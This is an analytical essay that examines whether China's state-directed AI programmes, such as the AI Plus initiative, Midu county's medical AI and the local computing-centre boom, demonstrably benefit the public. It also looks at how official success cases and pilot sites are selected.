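# Whether China's AI development is a reliable example of state-directed AI for public benefit

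## What is claimed for China's AI programmes and how the claim can be tested

China's central government has steered AI development through national plans since 2017. It sets targets, provides funding, buys AI systems and gives orders to lower officials, and it directs work on systems that private companies build as well as those that public bodies run. Officials say this has benefited ordinary people in clinics, schools and city services. Some writers abroad also recommend the Chinese approach to poorer countries. Critics and some scholars dispute these claims, though for quite different reasons.

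Xinhua, the state news agency, published a good example of the official case on 19 July 2026, two days after the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. *China's policy-industry synergy powers AI for inclusive growth* (2026) begins with Zhang Shuwang, a fruit grower outside Wuhan. The nearest wholesale market is 60 kilometres away, truck drivers disliked the trip, and some of the fruit spoiled in the orchard. Zhang now sends the fruit out in a small self-driving van and says annual income has risen by 30 to 40 percent or more. The article also describes a village doctor in the Lüliang Mountains who uses a diagnostic assistant from the company Xunfei Healthcare. Xinhua reported that the assistant has reached 811 county-level regions and given more than 250,000 primary-care doctors over 1.2 billion diagnostic recommendations.

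Xinhua argues that people who usually get new technology last are already benefiting from AI, and that national policy is a large part of the reason.

### The plans behind the claim

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. It wanted China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The numerical targets for these dates are all sums of money, with the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The goals also mention people's livelihoods, but without a figure that anyone could later check.

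One of the plan's four basic principles is "Market-Dominant", under which companies choose the technical route and develop the products, while government handles planning, support, regulation and security. The plan therefore does not describe a purely state-run effort, and a Chinese company's success is not automatically a success of the plan. The plan also covers welfare and public order in the same paragraph, where the State Council predicted that AI would make services in education, medical care and pensions more precise, and that it would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and help to maintain social stability.

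The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divides China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods: heavy investment and light regulation until early 2020; a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022; a looser period of catching up after ChatGPT appeared; and the present period, which began when the private company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. Carnegie argues that China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and control when they feel strong. Crediting state direction with a result therefore requires specifying the policy and the year.

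The programme now in force is AI Plus. China's State Council set it out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which it completed on 21 August 2025 and published five days later. It has six areas:

- Science and technology: models, datasets and research platforms to speed up discovery.
- Industry: AI in factories, farming, logistics, finance and other services.
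- Consumption: assistants, phones, computers, cars, home devices and robots.
- People's livelihoods: health assistants "accessible to all", help with diagnosis, virtual teachers and learning partners, care for old and disabled people, and job training.
- Governance: city operations, government paperwork, disaster prevention and environmental monitoring, and also early warning for public security and the identification of information online.
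- Global cooperation: open-source technology, help for countries of the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), and AI as "an international public good".

The State Council wants AI broadly integrated into all six areas by 2027. It wants an "intelligent economy" that is a major source of growth by 2030, and a full transition to a smart economy and society by 2035. It also set targets for the penetration rate, meaning the share of devices or users that officials count as having adopted AI. None of the dated goals is a health or learning outcome. The plan relies on public money, government procurement, technical standards and national pilot bases, which are shared platforms for trying out applications. A separate health plan followed as part of the same initiative. *Fusion of AI and healthcare shows China is bullish*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute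 that studies China, reports that Beijing wants AI in general use in primary care by 2030.

AI Plus then became part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's master plan for 2026 to 2030. The national legislature approved the plan on 12 March 2026, and Xinhua released the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* the next day. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the programme appears in Chapter 13, with a box that repeats the six areas. The plan's wording on welfare is more careful than that in state media. Officials are to "explore" how digital technology can improve primary care and promote fairness in education, so how to do this is still an open question. The tone was firmer by November, when an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, told reporters that AI applications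 were moving from individual pilot projects toward coordinated use (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026).

All of this establishes what the government intends. Evidence that anyone's health or schooling improved has to come from somewhere else.

### Who holds which view

Chinese officials present AI as a benefit to people at home and as something China can offer other countries. At the July conference, Xi Jinping called on all countries to take a people-centred approach and announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as a response to the Global South (Henan provincial government, *Xi calls for equitable AI governance*, 2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement that week, and by November China Daily put the number of founding members at 38. State media mostly support these claims with individual examples.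 People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) gives three: a residents' committee in Chongqing whose AI assistant takes requests at all hours, an asphalt factory in Shandong where manual operations in the control room fell by more than 80 percent, and a weather-warning system used in more than 50 countries.

Writers who recommend the Chinese approach to poorer countries tend to begin with access. Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, wrote in Asia Times that China's model "has particular appeal in the Global South" because it offers AI as cheap shared infrastructure, while Western firms rent out expensive proprietary systems. Majueran (2026), in *China's AI approach offers the Global South partnership over dependency*, makes much the same case on a Chinese diplomacy website. A government might buy Chinese systems for these reasons, but they are little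 evidence of whether patients or pupils do better afterwards. The commentator Muhammad Asif Noor adds the political argument that state oversight and national planning offer "a framework of accountability" and more room to correct course when AI does social damage.

Xiong's *AI Cures a Poor County* makes the most concrete proposal. Midu is a mountain county of 260,000 people in Yunnan province, which the state classed as poor until 2020. Its medical AI covers three county hospitals, eight township health centres and 89 village clinics. Xiong reports that diagnostic accuracy at first visits rose above 80 percent, that misdiagnoses fell by 20 percent in a year, and that outpatient waits fell from 25 minutes to five. Xiong offers a template based on Midu for countries short of doctors, in which government leads, a university supplies the technology and hospitals coordinate, but warns that "no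 one should copy Midu wholesale".

Jacob Dreyer, a writer who lives in Shanghai, is often favourable but claims less. The Ideas Letter's *AI, China's Invisible Scaffolding*, which Dreyer wrote after visiting hospitals in Yunnan, describes AI as a way to give the countryside the doctors it lacks. Dreyer does not present the province as a model for other countries. In a later New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Smart supremacy*, Dreyer wrote that AI "may be the answer" for rural schools and hospitals. Because that is a hope about the future, citing it as evidence of proven results would overstate Dreyer's claim.

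Critics say the main product of Chinese AI is control. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes AI as turning the state's control system into "a precision instrument" for managing the population and targeting groups at home and abroad. The Human Rights Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, supported that research. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, presents China's system as a warning to democracies. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* suggests that welfare and surveillance keep appearing in the same plans because the Communist Party's notion of "managing society" treats society as inherently unstable, and so in need of regulation and monitoring.

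Critics and defenders can both have their facts right. An AI system may shorten hospital queues in a city whose police use other AI tools to track dissidents. Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh the public benefit against the surveillance and how closely the two are connected.

A fourth group thinks there is too little evidence for a verdict. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, reviewed 72 works on how the United States, China and France turn AI resources into public capacity. On China, Tran concluded that counts of publications, patents and deployments "describe activity", and found far more about mandates and priorities than about what happened when someone challenged a particular decision. The review relies heavily on sources in English, and its subject, how institutions learn, is narrower than welfare. But it bears on Noor's point about correcting course, because a government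 can only correct problems it hears about. Jun Wu of Fudan University in Shanghai gives the defenders some support in *From innovation to deployment* (2025), arguing that China's approach could speed up digital inclusion, but concedes that promises of inclusivity "lack operational substance" and that channels for feedback from below are limited. Noor may still be right that a centralised state can change direction quickly once it decides to, but the scholars have found little evidence on whether bad news reaches the people who decide.

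### Four questions

"AI under state direction benefits the public, and others can learn from it" is several claims at once, and they need different kinds of evidence. It helps to take them apart:

1. Did state direction cause the result?
2. Do the published cases represent the rest?
3. Did anyone measure a benefit to people?
4. Does the benefit survive once harms enter the account?

Cause is usually the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe the same county in the same year both with and without a system. Evaluators therefore use a comparison group of similar people or places without the system, which shows what would have happened otherwise. For Zhang's van, that would mean looking at the incomes of nearby fruit growers who had no van, in case fruit prices rose for everyone that year.

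A randomised trial is the surest way to get a fair comparison, because chance decides who gets the system and the two groups otherwise differ only by luck. In *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, the developers of PreA, a medical AI they designed with local communities in China, report that consultations became nearly 29 percent shorter in a randomised trial they ran in hospitals. Where a whole clinic shares one tool, researchers can run a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns entire hospitals, villages or school classes.

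In Midu, for example, the effect of AI is hard to isolate without a comparison. The county began to merge its public health facilities into one network in 2022, put staff, budgets and purchasing under a single plan in September 2024, and launched the AI project that December. If misdiagnoses then fell, the cause may have been the software, the shared laboratories, or county specialists reading village scans. Comparing Midu with a neighbouring county that had the same merger but no AI would help separate the effect of the software from that of the merger, but Xiong gives no such comparison.

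Even a perfect trial showing that a tool helps patients cannot show that the tool exists, or reached them, because of state direction. The company Zelostech built Zhang's van, and Zhang's son suggested trying it. The state's contribution, Zelostech told Xinhua, was that many cities opened public roads to such vehicles and transport authorities supported them. That may well have been decisive, which could be tested by comparing cities that opened their roads early with similar cities that did not.

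Officials in China select and publicise model cases for others to copy, and they can't be expected to publicise failures. This leads to positive selection, in which a programme looks better than it is because the chosen sites or cases were likely to do well anyway. The 2017 plan, for example, calls for AI experiments in places "where the AI foundation is favorable", which would probably have outperformed the average without any experiment. Starting in such places is sensible, but the results are poor evidence of what the programme would do elsewhere.

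Midu, a poor county, looks like an exception to that rule, but it is unusual in another way. By Xiong's figures only 0.7 percent of Chinese hospitals use medical AI of this kind, and 84 percent of those deployments are in well-funded urban institutions. Xiong asks outright why Midu managed what 99.3 percent of hospitals had not. A case that needs that question cannot also stand for the typical result of national policy. (Xinhua's 811 county-level regions need not contradict the 0.7 percent. A region can enter the count when its village clinics have a tool that its hospitals lack.)

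Answering the third question requires distinguishing outcome measures from proxy measures. An outcome measure records what happened to people, such as strokes avoided or test scores gained. A proxy measure is used in place of an outcome, such as counting how often doctors opened a diagnostic tool instead of measuring whether diagnosis improved. Xinhua's 1.2 billion recommendations are a proxy. They come to roughly 4,800 for each doctor, and nobody can tell from the total how many were correct, how many the doctors followed, or how many changed a patient's treatment. The Ideas Letter essay also uses a proxy for Yunnan, where official figures give 26 million diagnostic suggestions in one year for a population of just under 47 million. Dreyer adds that misdiagnoses and needless referrals fell, but does not say by how much.

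A low usage count would still be a useful proxy, because a tool that no doctor opens cannot help anyone. A high count is weaker evidence of benefit, particularly where officials have orders to raise it. Midu's waiting times are better evidence, because saving a patient 20 minutes is itself a benefit, whatever caused it.

Public benefit is the gain in health, learning, safety, income or time that remains after subtracting financial costs and harms. The harms include wrong advice that a tired doctor accepts and lost privacy. The harm that divides opinion on China is control use, which means using a system or its data to watch, restrict or punish people for political or administrative ends. Control use is hard to weigh against the gains because the patient who benefits is seldom the activist who suffers, and there is no common unit for minutes saved in a waiting room and freedom lost. Evaluators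 can find out whether data from a welfare service reach the police, but how much that should count against the service is partly a moral judgement, on which reasonable people will differ.

### Doing good and setting an example

A programme can benefit the public and still be a poor example for other countries. Suppose that patients in Midu are better off, mostly because of the merged budgets and shared laboratories. A health ministry elsewhere that bought only the software would miss most of the benefit. Or suppose the software does help, but only because its developers could tune it on more than 70 million local health records. A country with paper files would then get much less from it. Xiong recognises this problem and argues that the lesson other countries can use is to reform the organisation first and introduce the technology second. That is plausible, but it is inferred from one county,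 and testing it would require counties that introduced the technology first.

Weak evidence for a benefit doesn't show that the benefit is absent, so Tran leaves the question open wherever documentation is lacking, in all three countries reviewed. Governments borrowing from China's approach need more proof for changes that are harder to reverse. A ministry can try a diagnostic tool in ten clinics and easily drop it a year later. Putting a nation's health records and policing under one central system is much harder to undo, and a government considering it should want much stronger evidence than a fruit grower's income and a count of recommendations.

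## How the state directs AI and which results it can take credit for

Crediting a result to state direction requires knowing what the state did, which in China varies considerably from project to project. An order from Beijing passes through ministries, provinces and cities before it reaches a clinic or a company, and officials at each level add money, rules or targets of their own.

### From the State Council to the clinic

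The State Council's (2025) AI Plus directive, addressed to every provincial-level government and ministry, mostly sets goals, such as a penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also calls for public money and procurement, and for "fault tolerance" systems, which should make it safer to try an application that might fail. It gives little detail on how a province should reach 70 percent. More detailed instructions come in ministry and provincial plans. Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, describes the percentages in *China's next five-year bet on AI* as signals that show party officials and firms where to put their effort.

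Ministries turn the goals into plans for their own fields. In April 2026 the Ministry of Education published a plan, which it presents as following from the AI Plus directive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). CSET has also translated the equivalent plan for manufacturing, in which officials promise to promote three to five general-purpose large models in factories and specialised models for every branch of industry. Ministries have considerable freedom because they write the plans and choose what to count.

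Provincial targets tend to be about industry. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Liaoning province responded to AI Plus by planning an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A province could meet a target like that without benefiting patients or pupils.

Local governments also supply most of the direct financial support, according to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a study by two legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models, up to 100 million for using them, and another 100 million for AI in fields such as advanced manufacturing. Guizhou offers data centres cheap electricity and land. Shandong, which has a long history of manufacturing, supports suppliers of humanoid robots. Local officials have a personal interest in these schemes because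 their superiors judge them partly on measurable development.

Sometimes a local project comes before the national plan. Guizhou began building up cloud computing in 2011. The central government later made the province a pilot zone for big data, and in 2021 included it in a national scheme to place computing in the west of the country, where land and power are cheap. Beijing can take credit for expanding Guizhou's project, but little credit for the idea.

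Cities also decide which rules to enforce. In 2022 Wuhan allowed the technology company Baidu to run driverless taxis on public roads, although no national law settled who would be liable for a crash. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them in the city, and that year one collided with a pedestrian. Zhang Shuwang, a fruit grower who uses a delivery van outside Wuhan, depends on the same kind of official permission. In these cases the state contributed by letting a company try something early, and the public carried some of the risk.

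Officials also influence AI development through government purchases. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that the government buys about $5.6 billion of AI a year. Their earlier research on facial recognition suggests that government orders stimulated innovation by the companies that won them. Cheng and Lim argue that, contrary to a common assumption, these companies don't get free use of government data, because contracts and regulations restrict what they may do with it. Many firms, they say, rely on public, synthetic or in-house data instead. Practice evidently varies, since the developers of Midu county's medical AI could tune it on tens of millions of local health records.

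Midu's AI project began eight months before the State Council issued the AI Plus directive, so the directive cannot have caused it. However, the AI Plus slogan was already in use when the project began, because the government had announced it in its 2024 work report.

Companies that the state directs to adopt AI still have to make the technology work. *The AI Plus initiative*, an analysis by the consultancy Trivium China, cites a 2022 survey of executives at state-owned enterprises, in which only 4.5 percent said their internal digital transformation was meeting expectations. Sixty percent said their company was at an early stage, with digital tools confined to one unit or process. The government wants these companies to lead the adoption of AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Trivium quotes, argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is better at inventing technologies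 than at spreading them through the economy. This is partly because small firms across many industries adopt a general-purpose technology fastest when markets push them to. On that view, central direction could slow the spread of AI through the economy, which AI Plus is meant to promote.

### How far the state is in charge

Many accounts of Chinese AI describe a command system in which private companies are tools of the party. Cheng and Lim think this contains "a grain of truth" but leaves out most of the bargaining. They looked at the 15 companies that the science ministry named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019, and found that the state owned on average 6.17 percent of them in December 2024. Even that average overstates the typical holding. By their table, ten of the 15 had no state equity at all, and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, at 41.6 percent, accounts for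 nearly half of the total. (Their text says that the state holds shares in only three of the companies, but the table lists five.)

The state can also influence companies through shareholdings and political ties. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms group, agreed to buy 15 percent of the voice-recognition company iFlytek in a deal that gave it a board seat and a place on a new strategy committee. In other companies, state bodies hold "golden shares", often just 1 percent of the company, which can carry a veto over major investments or the choice of executives. Founders may also sit in the national legislature or its advisory body. Cheng and Lim argue that managers keep control of daily business under these arrangements but pay close attention to what officials want.

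Companies also influence the state. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has submitted more than 50 proposals to the legislature, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used a seat on the advisory body to press for rules that favour self-driving cars. The Carnegie Endowment describes a clearer case of companies getting results. In April 2023 regulators drafted rules for generative AI that would have required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected publicly, companies including Baidu lobbied privately, and the final version that July was much softer.

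This evidence makes it hard to defend the view that the state simply commands AI development, but ownership is a poor guide to power in China. The authorities stopped Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute in 2020, and they have wiped out most of the for-profit tutoring industry. Carnegie's account of policy swinging between growth and control helps explain why both views of the state's power can seem right, since companies were giving way to regulators in 2021 and regulators were giving way to companies in 2023. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not reveal every channel of influence, and they collected their ownership figures just before DeepSeek's breakthrough made officials much more interested in AI start-ups.

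Companies probably have real freedom within limits that the leadership can change at short notice. When a company does well after regulators relax a rule, the state can take credit only for removing an obstacle it created, and a foreign government that never had the rule would have nothing to copy.

### Three kinds of state role

Sorting cases by what the state did makes it easier to see what it can take credit for:

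- **The state founds and pays for the project.** A county that plans and finances its own computing centre is an example. The state gets the credit if people benefit, and the blame if nobody uses the building.
- **A company builds the system and a public institution uses it.** Village clinics that use the diagnostic assistant from Xunfei Healthcare, part of the iFlytek group, belong here. The company deserves credit for how good the advice is. The state deserves it for getting the tool into places where a company might see no profit.
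- **A company builds the system privately and the state adopts it after it has succeeded.** The state can take credit for spreading the system, and for whatever good that does, but not for inventing it.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. iFlytek has had a state-owned shareholder for over a decade, and private investors put money into many of the computing centres that local governments promoted. The categories are still useful because defenders of the Chinese approach often cite DeepSeek as if it belonged at the top of the list.

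The state can take the least credit for DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reports that the company dates from 2023 and belongs to a hedge fund, Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management. Liang Wenfeng founded both. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet, and DeepSeek took no outside venture capital until 2026. China's leaders seemed surprised, according to Carnegie, when DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 and it performed close to the best American systems.

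After DeepSeek's success, the party leadership soon invited prominent AI developers to high-level meetings. Local governments and state-owned companies hurried to install DeepSeek's models, and some doctors began to consult them. DeepSeek, a private company, also shaped the national plan. Trivium thinks its success persuaded Beijing of the value of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and the State Council then gave open source its own passage in the AI Plus directive.

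Praise for DeepSeek came with controls. Carnegie cites reports that officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

The state's money reached DeepSeek in June 2026, about 17 months after R1. DeepSeek raised roughly 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in that round, including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. Most investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and their money locked in for five years. The Decoder reports that the only exception was the state's national AI investment fund, which bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights. A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion from investors including some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions,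 according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

So state investment cannot explain R1. The state may have helped indirectly, through public universities or through censorship and regulation that shield the home market from Western competitors, but those policies are much broader than an AI plan. State direction may matter more to DeepSeek's later work. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in The Wire China that the national fund's purpose is to tie DeepSeek more closely to Chinese suppliers. The company has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's chips. If Chinese hospitals and schools one day run good AI cheaply on Chinese hardware, state direction may deserve some of the credit.

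### Whether state money buys results

DeepSeek is one company, and an unusual one, but economists have compared thousands of firms that did and did not receive public money.

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) reports the most discouraging results. It uses disclosures that companies on China's stock exchanges have had to make since 2007, listing the direct subsidies they receive and the stated reasons. Disclosed subsidies rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. The paper sorts the payments into seven types and compares them with each firm's total factor productivity, the output that its labour and capital do not explain. Less productive firms tended to get more money, and their relative productivity then fell further. Even subsidies for research or new equipment had no positive link with later productivity growth.

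Subsidies did go together with higher employment. An official whose main aim was to keep people in work might call that a success, and steady jobs are a public benefit, though not the one that AI plans promise. The study has clear limits, most of which its authors point out. It covers large listed companies in all industries, leaves out cheap loans and tax breaks, and ends before the present AI boom. It is also mainly descriptive. If officials subsidise companies that are already in trouble, productivity may fall afterwards for reasons unrelated to the subsidy.

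Other studies disagree, sometimes about the same programme. Branstetter and colleagues describe two studies of Innofund, a grant scheme for small technology firms. One matched firms that got grants with similar firms that did not, and found that the firms with grants had more patents, exports and sales of new products. The other used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above the cut-off for a grant with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity, and found no gain in survival, patents or venture funding. The second comparison is probably fairer, because firms just either side of the cut-off are nearly alike, whereas matching can miss whatever impressed the officials who awarded the grants.

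*Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) found that subsidies encouraged innovation in higher-technology industries but still lowered firms' economic performance. A ministry that counted only new products would therefore have reported success despite the harm to firms' performance.

Beraja and colleagues study AI more directly, and their findings are more encouraging. They traced 1,863 government venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies. In the decade to mid-2023, these funds invested $912 billion across all sectors. About 23 percent of that, some $210 billion, went to AI firms. Private funds cluster on the rich coast, while government funds are spread more evenly and reach poorer inland regions. The AI firms that government funds chose had made fewer major software products than privately backed ones, but they afterwards increased their software output faster.

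Private investors seem to take note of which AI firms the government backs. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research, reports that among AI firms with both government and private investors, the government invested first in 71 percent of cases. Private money was more likely to follow when officials had picked the firm directly than when public money reached it through another fund. The researchers infer that investors value the choice itself as information, perhaps about which firms suit the government's plans.

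This is the best evidence that state money helps AI companies, but it is not conclusive. A firm that starts with two products can double its output more easily than one with twenty. The firms may also have grown because local governments became their customers, which would help the firms but would not show that their software was good. Some of the investment data come from disclosures that over-represent prominent and successful deals, although the researchers checked them against company registrations. SCCEI concludes that it is unclear whether the extra innovation was worth the cost.

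The two main studies do not necessarily conflict, because Branstetter and colleagues looked at cash for mature companies, while Beraja and colleagues looked at investment in young ones, which are more often held back by a lack of capital. Neither group tried to measure whether patients, pupils or residents benefited.

Meanwhile, the state has taken a larger part in financing AI. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. Successful Chinese AI companies without state money will therefore become harder to find, and it will be harder to tell whether those that have it needed it.

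### The idle data centres

Doubts about state funding are most visible in computing centres. After ChatGPT appeared, Beijing encouraged local officials to build AI data centres quickly. TechRadar reports that officials and private investors announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that builders had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Then the market for renting out AI chips weakened. In March 2025, *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (AIwire, 2025) summarised an MIT Technology Review investigation in which industry sources described many new buildings as empty. The most widely repeated figure was that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was idle. This figure deserves some caution because MIT Technology Review took it from Chinese news outlets and "up to" makes it an upper limit.

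Construction of AI computing centres continued regardless. China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (one PFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations a second), according to official figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). By June 2026 it had 2.45 million PFLOPS in more than 500 working centres, with nearly 400 more centres planned or under construction, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. If the two totals cover the same thing, capacity grew by more than half in six months.

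Much of this capacity is still unused. Huxiu cites a government research academy's estimate that China's AI chips could have supplied about 3.8 billion hours of work in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. A research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30 percent. These figures cover all centres, while the 80 percent figure covered only new ones, so we can't tell from them whether the problem has eased. Even if the rate of use stayed constant, though, a much larger stock of chips would do much more work.

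Yet companies cannot get enough computing power. Alibaba's chief executive says almost no chips in its cloud servers are idle, and ByteDance has invested more than $2.1 billion in data centres in Malaysia. A Shanghai industry executive told a conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," as reported in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Amanda Liang (2026) explains in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that developers of large models want advanced chips, which are scarce, while older and weaker ones sit idle because software does not run well on them or because nobody has matched them with customers.

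Huxiu blames the measures officials use. Local governments judge a computing centre by the money invested, the number of racks and its rated computing power, while operators care about how many hours customers pay for. Local governments followed Beijing's signal, and too few asked who the customers would be. One county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan, and 119 of the country's 293 prefecture-level cities name AI in their current five-year plans.

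*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls it a lazy assumption that Chinese data centres are empty. It tracks more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, more than it counts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and finds that one large technology company leases a fifth of the national total. It also warns that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its figures and Huxiu's could both be right, because a company can lease a hall and leave some of the chips in it idle. A comparison with the rate of use in other countries would also help, since no data centre is busy all the time.

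### Whether the waste was worth it

Some defenders accept that there was waste but argue that it brought some benefit. An essay in Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based magazine, compares the idle centres to "dark fiber", the optical cable that telecoms companies laid during the internet boom and that went unused until traffic grew. Owners can refit the centres for new uses, and start-ups in poorer western regions can meanwhile rent computing cheaply. A new centre in Zhengzhou has reportedly given local technology firms vouchers for free computing. Angela Zhang argues more broadly that Beijing now manages innovation much as a technology company manages a platform, and that critics who judge each investment separately miss its value to the whole supply chain.

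This argument has some merit. Private investors also overbuild in a boom, and a government that waits for proven demand may leave its poorer regions with nothing. Beraja and colleagues' finding that public funds reach places where private funds are scarce supports the point about access. The comparison with cable is weaker. Cable lasts for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a centre that fills up in 2029 will have wasted most of what it spent on chips in 2024. The building and its power supply will keep their value better.

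The State Council itself seems to regard waste as a problem. Its AI Plus directive called for better evaluation of state investments in AI, which Trivium interprets as concern that funding weak firms leaves less money for good ones. Arcesati notes that many of the local governments now joining AI Plus are short of cash. If they build a computing centre that sits idle, they lose whatever else the money could have bought, which in a poor county might well have been more doctors.

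## How pilot sites and success cases are chosen

Chinese ministries and local governments publish many lists of successful AI projects, and they also choose the pilot sites where officials try out a policy or system before wider use. State media report on projects from both, so how a project is selected affects what others can learn from its results. An idle computing centre, for example, is unlikely to appear on an official list of successes.

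### From a ministry's call to a national example

The industry ministry's 2025 search for "typical" AI cases is a useful example because documents are available for most of its stages. "Typical" is a slightly misleading translation of *dianxing*, which can mean typical, but which officials use for an example that others should learn from. The ministry wanted model cases, so a project with average results would have had little chance of being chosen.

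The ministry announced the search on 15 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on list of selected* (2026). Guangdong's Department of Industry and Information Technology (2025) passed the call on to its cities on 26 November in a notice marked "extra urgent", with lists due by 18 December. Companies, universities and other institutions could volunteer projects, and city officials would check the applications before the province forwarded them. A project had to be in use already and to have produced results, which ruled out projects that had failed or would take longer to show effects. Applicants also needed sound finances over the past three years and a clean record.

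The quotas improved the chances of places that had already won an official selection. Cities with separate status in the state plan, such as Shenzhen, and companies owned by the central government could each nominate up to 30 cases. An area that already held national status as an AI pioneer zone could nominate 20 more outside the local quota.

Experts reviewed the nominations, and the ministry took public comments on its choices until 1 July 2026. The final list had 285 cases. Haibao News' *16 Cases in Shandong Included in MIIT's List of Typical AI Application* (2026) reported that 16 came from Shandong, which ranked third in the country. The article appeared in English on Shandong's investment website, where a foreign investor or journalist could learn about the winners but not how many projects had applied.

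Once a success case has been publicized, other localities copy it. In May 2026 Chongqing's municipal government issued a circular, *关于印发2025年度重庆市经济建设领域改革发展最佳实践案例的通知* (2026), that named 15 "best practice" cases in economic policy and told every district to study them. The first case listed was a campaign to expand the software industry, which grew from 282 billion yuan in 2021 to 502 billion in 2025. Officials ran the campaign with six ledgers, including one for publicity. The State Council has for years commended local practice in similar circulars.

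Some plans set the number of successes in advance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) calls for officials to popularise 500 typical uses of AI in factories and select 1,000 benchmark enterprises by 2027. It also calls for them to "actively publicize China's benchmark AI cases" at international events. *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* (Chu, 2026) reports a target of 3,000 companies for a national pool of AI service providers by the end of 2027, with at least 100 in every province that hosts a national pilot zone for AI applications. Officials who must select 1,000 benchmark enterprises will presumably do so even if fewer merit selection.

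### Choosing where to try AI

Officials choose pilot sites before the results are known, but they can choose places that are likely to succeed.

The clearest example is the AI pilot zone, a city where the government tries out AI technology and rules. Under the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), a city could normally apply only if its core AI industry was worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) and related industries more than 20 billion. It also needed AI research institutes, big-data and cloud centres, and a special fund for AI. These requirements favoured cities that were already strong in AI. The provincial government reviewed the application, and then experts chosen by the ministry assessed it. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence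 Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* lists the first five cities chosen as Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Hefei and Shenzhen.

Each year, the local government reported on its own zone's progress, and the Ministry of Science and Technology promised to evaluate the zone "in due course". The zone proposed which of its practices other places should copy, and the ministry refined them and offered them to the rest of the country. The ministry also asked for progress, results and breakthroughs to be publicized promptly. It did not ask for similar publicity for poor results, although it did want long-term "social experiments" that objectively recorded how AI affected jobs and incomes. A year later, the ministry replaced these rules with its revised *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020), and the zones still went to cities that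 were already strong in AI.

The newer national AI application pilot bases have the narrower job of testing products between the laboratory and full use. China has more than 30 of them, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). One of Xinhua's examples is an industrial software base in Jinan, Shandong. It is under construction, but its technical lead already promises 20 demonstration projects and a model that others can copy.

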